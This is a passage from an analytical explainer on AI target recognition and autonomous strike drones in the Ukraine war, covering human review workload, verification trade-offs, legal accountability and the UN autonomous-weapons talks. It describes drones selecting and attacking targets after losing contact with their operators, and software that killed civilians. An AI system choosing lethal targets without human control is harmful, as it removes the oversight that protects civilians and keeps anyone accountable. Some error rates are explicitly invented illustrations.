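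It is also unclear whether the rule requires a person to approve a strike or only gives them the chance to object. CSIS reports that humans still make strike decisions, but describes the practice as letting operators override autonomous functions. If the operator is distracted or the radio link fails, a strike that needs approval does not happen, but one that the operator can only override goes ahead. At the time of CSIS's research, Ukraine had no definition of an autonomous weapon in law or official policy that could have settled the question.

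### Confirming, judging and ordering

At least three decisions come between the model's label and a strike.

| Decision | What it has to settle | Who makes it, according to public accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming the label | Whether the object is, for example, a troop carrier | The operator who opens the alert in Vezha |
| Judging the target | Whether the law allows an attack on it | Whoever plans or approves the attack; the role of legal advisers is not public |
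| Ordering the strike | Whether to use a drone on it now | Often the commander responsible for the area |

A correct label can still lead to an unlawful attack. An operator may correctly confirm the label "troop carrier" for a vehicle that its crew is using only as an ambulance. If the commander then treats the label as proof that the vehicle is a lawful target, nobody has fulfilled the legal duty to verify that it is. This check is easy to skip, and James Andreasen's list of what a DELTA record can hold includes no entry for a legal judgement.

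A strike drone pilot who comes across a truck may make all three decisions himself in less than a minute. He has an advantage over a distant commander because he sees the truck live and from closer up. But if he mistakes a farmer's truck for a military one, nobody else can notice the mistake.

### How many people checking would take

People could check all of Kurier's 50,000 images at 20 seconds each in 278 hours of work a day, or only about 35 eight-hour shifts. Twenty seconds may be enough to recognize a truck, but not to find out what it is being used for. Checking only the 2,360 daily alerts from the invented example, at two minutes each, would take about 79 hours, or ten shifts.

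With ten shifts a day, three or four people are on duty at any time. Four people can check 120 alerts an hour, somewhat more than the average of 98, but alerts don't arrive evenly. If a Russian assault triples the number to 295 for one hour, 175 alerts are left over, and the four would need about eight hours to clear them while new ones keep coming in. To keep up during the assault, when the most strikes depend on their answers, they would have to cut each check from two minutes to 49 seconds.

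Approving strikes takes time too. Ukraine recorded about 8,300 drone hits a day in October 2026. Five minutes of thought before each would take about 690 hours a day, or 86 eight-hour shifts, not counting the attacks that missed. The work is spread over many units, but Ukraine says that strikes using AI increased tenfold in 2026, according to InternetUA's summary of a Financial Times report. If the same commanders had to approve ten times as many strikes in the same working hours, they would have a tenth of the time for each.

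### A second look and a second sensor

Another person could check the target as a safeguard, but how much this helps depends on what that person looks at. In the earlier calculation, operators who checked the 2,360 alerts accepted 1,176 real vehicles and 48 false alarms. Both the model and an operator got those 48 pictures wrong, so many other people probably would too.

The next table uses invented rates. A second person who sees the same picture accepts 95% of the real vehicles and 80% of the false alarms. A different sensor, whose errors are unrelated to the camera's, confirms 84% of the real vehicles and 5% of the false alarms.

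| Second check | Real vehicles kept | False alarms left | Share of targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,176 | 48 | 3.9% |
| Another person, same picture | 1,117 | 38 | 3.3% |
| Different sensor | 988 | 2 | 0.2% |

The second person removes 10 of the 48 false alarms, and the second sensor removes 46. But the sensor check also drops 188 real vehicles from the list, compared with 59 for the second person. A unit could treat the dropped vehicles as unconfirmed and keep watching them.

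Commanders can easily overestimate how much confirmation they have. If the model labels a barn as a truck, an operator accepts the label, and an analyst repeats it in a report, the commander seems to have three sources, but all three depend on one picture. The commander would have to ask which sensor each report came from before relying on them.

A second sensor, such as a thermal camera, can rule out a barn, but somebody has to watch what a vehicle does to tell an armoured ambulance from a troop carrier.

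### Satellite images within 15 minutes

Sereda's *Ukraine is using real-time satellite imagery to speed up drone strikes* summarises a June 2026 Wall Street Journal report that includes an example of both methods. A small unit in south-eastern Ukraine had noticed a building among dense trees, but its reconnaissance drone could not see enough through the leaves. Satellite sensors detected armoured vehicles beside the building. The unit then watched the place for three days, concluded that Russian officers were planning operations there, and attacked the building and the vehicles with drones.

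The satellite provided information that the drone's camera could not, but it didn't show what the building was for. The unit needed the three days to work that out. In another case, soldiers compared new and old satellite images of a site in occupied territory and concluded from the changes that it was an ammunition depot. They used only one kind of sensor, but images from two dates are still more informative than a single image.

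Images from Vantor, an American satellite company, reach soldiers' phones and tablets about 15 minutes after the company receives them. A truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers ten kilometres in that time, so the images are more useful for buildings and depots than for moving vehicles. The developers and the soldiers involved say that the time between detecting a target and striking it has fallen by 90%. They have an interest in the technology's success, and Sereda gives no average in hours or minutes.

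Nand Mulchandani, a former chief technology officer of the CIA, warned in the same report that removing steps from how information is checked increases the risk of error. His warning applies here if units saved time by checking less, rather than just by waiting less for images. Suppose a strike used to take ten hours and now takes one. If nine of the ten hours were spent waiting for an image, the unit can still check for a full hour. If only five were spent waiting, checking must have fallen from five hours to one. The report doesn't break down the time, and nobody has published the number of wrong strikes before and after the change. The three days of watching show that at least one unit still took its time.

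### What waiting costs

Delay can also get people killed. If a gun gets away because an analyst asked for another picture, it can shell Ukrainian soldiers an hour later. One participant told the Journal that every destroyed ammunition depot saves the lives of at least a few Ukrainian soldiers. Franz-Stefan Gady, a military analyst, considers the shrinking time between detection and strike one of the war's main tactical trends, so a unit that checks slowly will lose targets that others would have hit.

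A simple comparison shows when another check is worthwhile. Let q be the chance that the check reveals a wrong target, c the harm of striking a wrong target, p the chance that the target is right, e the chance that a right target escapes during the check, and b the benefit of hitting it. The check is worth making if:

q × c > p × e × b

Suppose 4% of the targets on a list are wrong, so p is 0.96, and one in ten real targets escapes during a check. If a wrong strike does 19 times as much harm as a right one does good, the check is worthwhile even if it exposes only about one wrong target per 200 on the list. If the target is a gun about to fire on a trench full of soldiers, hitting it might do ten times as much good. The check would then have to expose about one wrong target per 20 on the list, or 5%. Only 4% are wrong, so striking at once would be the better choice.

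The result depends on how much the commander values each life, and people will disagree about this. The legal duty to verify targets also applies even when the calculation favours a quick strike, although less verification is feasible when an attack is imminent.

Attacks can become faster and still leave time for checking. According to Financial Times figures summarized by InternetUA, the path from detection to a possible attack took about 20 minutes early in the war, and software now completes individual stages in under two minutes, sometimes in seconds. If a whole attack now took two minutes, a commander could add three minutes to check the target with a second sensor and still be four times as fast as before. But a unit under fire will want to use the saved time for more strikes, and if it always does, approval becomes a formality even though the rule requiring it has not changed.

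According to CSIS, Ukrainian forces want in the long term to automate as much as they usefully can, from gathering intelligence to following a target, and limit people to the decision to engage. That would increase the pressure on the person making the decision, who could still veto a strike but would get nearly all his information about the target from software.

### Drones that hold or choose a target

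Recognition software on a strike drone gives people fewer chances to catch a wrong label than Avengers does, and it is becoming more common. More than 200 Ukrainian companies work on drones that use AI, and soldiers can order 46 of their products from a state online marketplace, according to ForUA. The products include modules for recognising targets and for steering the drone during its final approach.

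Many of these drones only track a target the pilot has marked on his screen, such as a truck. CSIS reports that drones with autonomous navigation hit their targets in about 70 to 80% of attempts, against 10 to 20% without it, so one or two drones can achieve what would otherwise take eight or nine. The pilot has identified the truck before the attack, but he may be unable to stop the drone afterwards. CSIS gives a maximum lock-on distance of two kilometres in good conditions, which a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers in 72 seconds. If the link is down during that time, nobody can call off the attack, even if a civilian car pulls up next to the truck.

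In June 2026 Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, described to New Scientist a test in which drones, rather than people, chose the targets. InternetUA reported that quadcopters flew to the front and switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which they were to find and attack any target in a set area. According to a later InternetUA article, the test took place near Bakhmut about two years before Kokhanovskyi described it, and the drones lost contact with their operators once they had entered the area. Toggweiler writes in *Ukraine*, an article for the Swiss news site Watson, that the drones killed Russian soldiers and destroyed a lorry.

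The evidence for the deaths is indirect. Drones with human pilots later flew over the area and found a couple of dead soldiers, but many weapons kill people near Bakhmut, so something else may have killed them. With no link to the quadcopters, nobody saw what they attacked, so nobody can say how often the software was wrong. The operators would not have known if a quadcopter had dived at a tree stump or a stretcher party.

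If Kokhanovskyi's account is accurate, the test did not meet the rule the ministry declares today, unless launching a drone into an area counts as the final decision to strike whatever it finds there. The method did not spread widely. A Ukrainian commander, speaking only for his own pilots, said they use only semi-autonomous systems, in which people always make the key decisions.

At the invented error rates, drones that attacked every alert without a human check would hit something other than an enemy vehicle in about one attack in five, even at the high threshold.

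Russia is experimenting with such weapons too. On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), citing The New York Times, calls these the first documented civilian deaths from a drone with Russia's experimental AI targeting system. The drone was heading for the petrol station but hit a wall, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). Ukrainian investigators examined this wreck and several others, and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target.

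*A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that investigators found a small Nvidia computer in the wreck, with unencrypted software for recognising objects. This is good evidence that the drone could recognise targets, but weaker evidence that no person was steering it at the end, since a drone with such software can still have a pilot. The investigators also belong to one side in the war. People had sent the armed drone into a city, whether the software or a pilot then chose the target.

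It is uncertain how long people will keep making the final decision. *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* ("Without GPS and a constant link", 2026), from the Ukrainian news agency УНН, reports that AI cannot yet fully replace the operator. In October 2026 the news agency RBC-Ukraine asked experts about President Zelensky's warning that AI could take over battlefield decisions within months.

### Who answers for a mistake

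Nobody can punish a model for a wrong label. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, said in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that the commander remains accountable and must make sure the use of force is lawful.

The state's legal responsibility is fairly clear. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a war is responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, and may have to pay compensation for violations. Ukraine could not avoid this responsibility by blaming Avengers or a company that trained a model on Ukrainian data.

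Individuals are harder to hold responsible. Article 85 treats an attack on civilians as a grave breach only if the attacker acted wilfully, which lawyers commonly take to include recklessness but not ordinary carelessness. Suppose a model labels a civilian van as a military vehicle. An operator accepts the label, a commander approves the strike without opening the picture, and a pilot flies to the coordinates. Each has relied on the step before, and perhaps none of them was reckless, so there may be nobody to prosecute for the deaths of the van's passengers.

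What people knew can affect how much they are to blame for a mistaken strike. A commander who has read that the software's labels are wrong one time in five at night, and who still orders night strikes without further checks, has a much weaker excuse than one who has never seen an error rate. This gives an army a reason not to measure the software's errors, because its commanders are then easier to excuse. A duty to test the software would remove that incentive.

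Investigators reviewing a strike would need to know which picture the commander opened, how long he looked at it, which other reports he had and whether anyone objected. Public descriptions of DELTA don't mention whether it records how a commander approved a strike. Outsiders may learn even less from software on board a drone. Russia's code was readable in the wreck, but Ukrainian developers encrypt theirs so that Russia cannot copy it, according to CSIS. An outside investigator who found a Ukrainian drone would therefore depend on the army's own records.

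### The UN talks and software that only advises

States have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by their expert group, contains much of what the Ukrainian rule lacks. It calls for human judgement and control suited to the context, limits on the area and duration of an attack, operator training and measures against automation bias. It also states that responsibility cannot pass to machines and would require states to have effective procedures for investigating incidents.

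These provisions apply only to weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Avengers identifies objects but cannot attack them, so the provisions do not cover it, however much a commander relies on its labels.

The group met again from 31 August to 4 September 2026, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. On the last day, the chair explained how to read the latest definition, as recorded in an automatic, unofficial UN transcript. He said the definition depends on what a system can do rather than what its makers built it for. He also distinguished targets that soldiers have picked themselves, such as a particular formation, from a category within which the system picks the objects. The table applies his explanation to the Ukrainian examples.

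| System | Who picks the object | Within the definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Avengers | People, after an alert | No |
| Drone that can only hold a truck its pilot has marked | The pilot | Probably not |
| Drone that attacks any target it finds in an area | The software | Yes |

The definition is based on what a weapon can do, so a drone with a "Terminator" mode would probably fall within it even if its crew never used that mode. States still disagree about what human control would mean for such weapons. Turkey put on record its view that the text does not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use.

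In November the treaty's members met in Geneva to decide whether to turn this work into law. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count of supporters halfway through the week. But the members decide by consensus. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, the draft still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions at about two in the morning. Russia objected, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone.

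The states now have two years to propose rules, which may turn out to be optional, according to NPR. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this mandate a significant step forward (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). It gives the talks a task, but any one state can still block a binding result.

Even a binding treaty along these lines would not cover the work of Avengers' operators, which would remain subject to the existing laws of war and Ukraine's own rule. The treaty would apply, however, if a label from Avengers could send a drone to attack without anyone's approval. The draft defines an autonomous weapon as an integrated combination of weapons and other technology, so the server and the drone together would fit the definition even if the recognition software were not on the drone.
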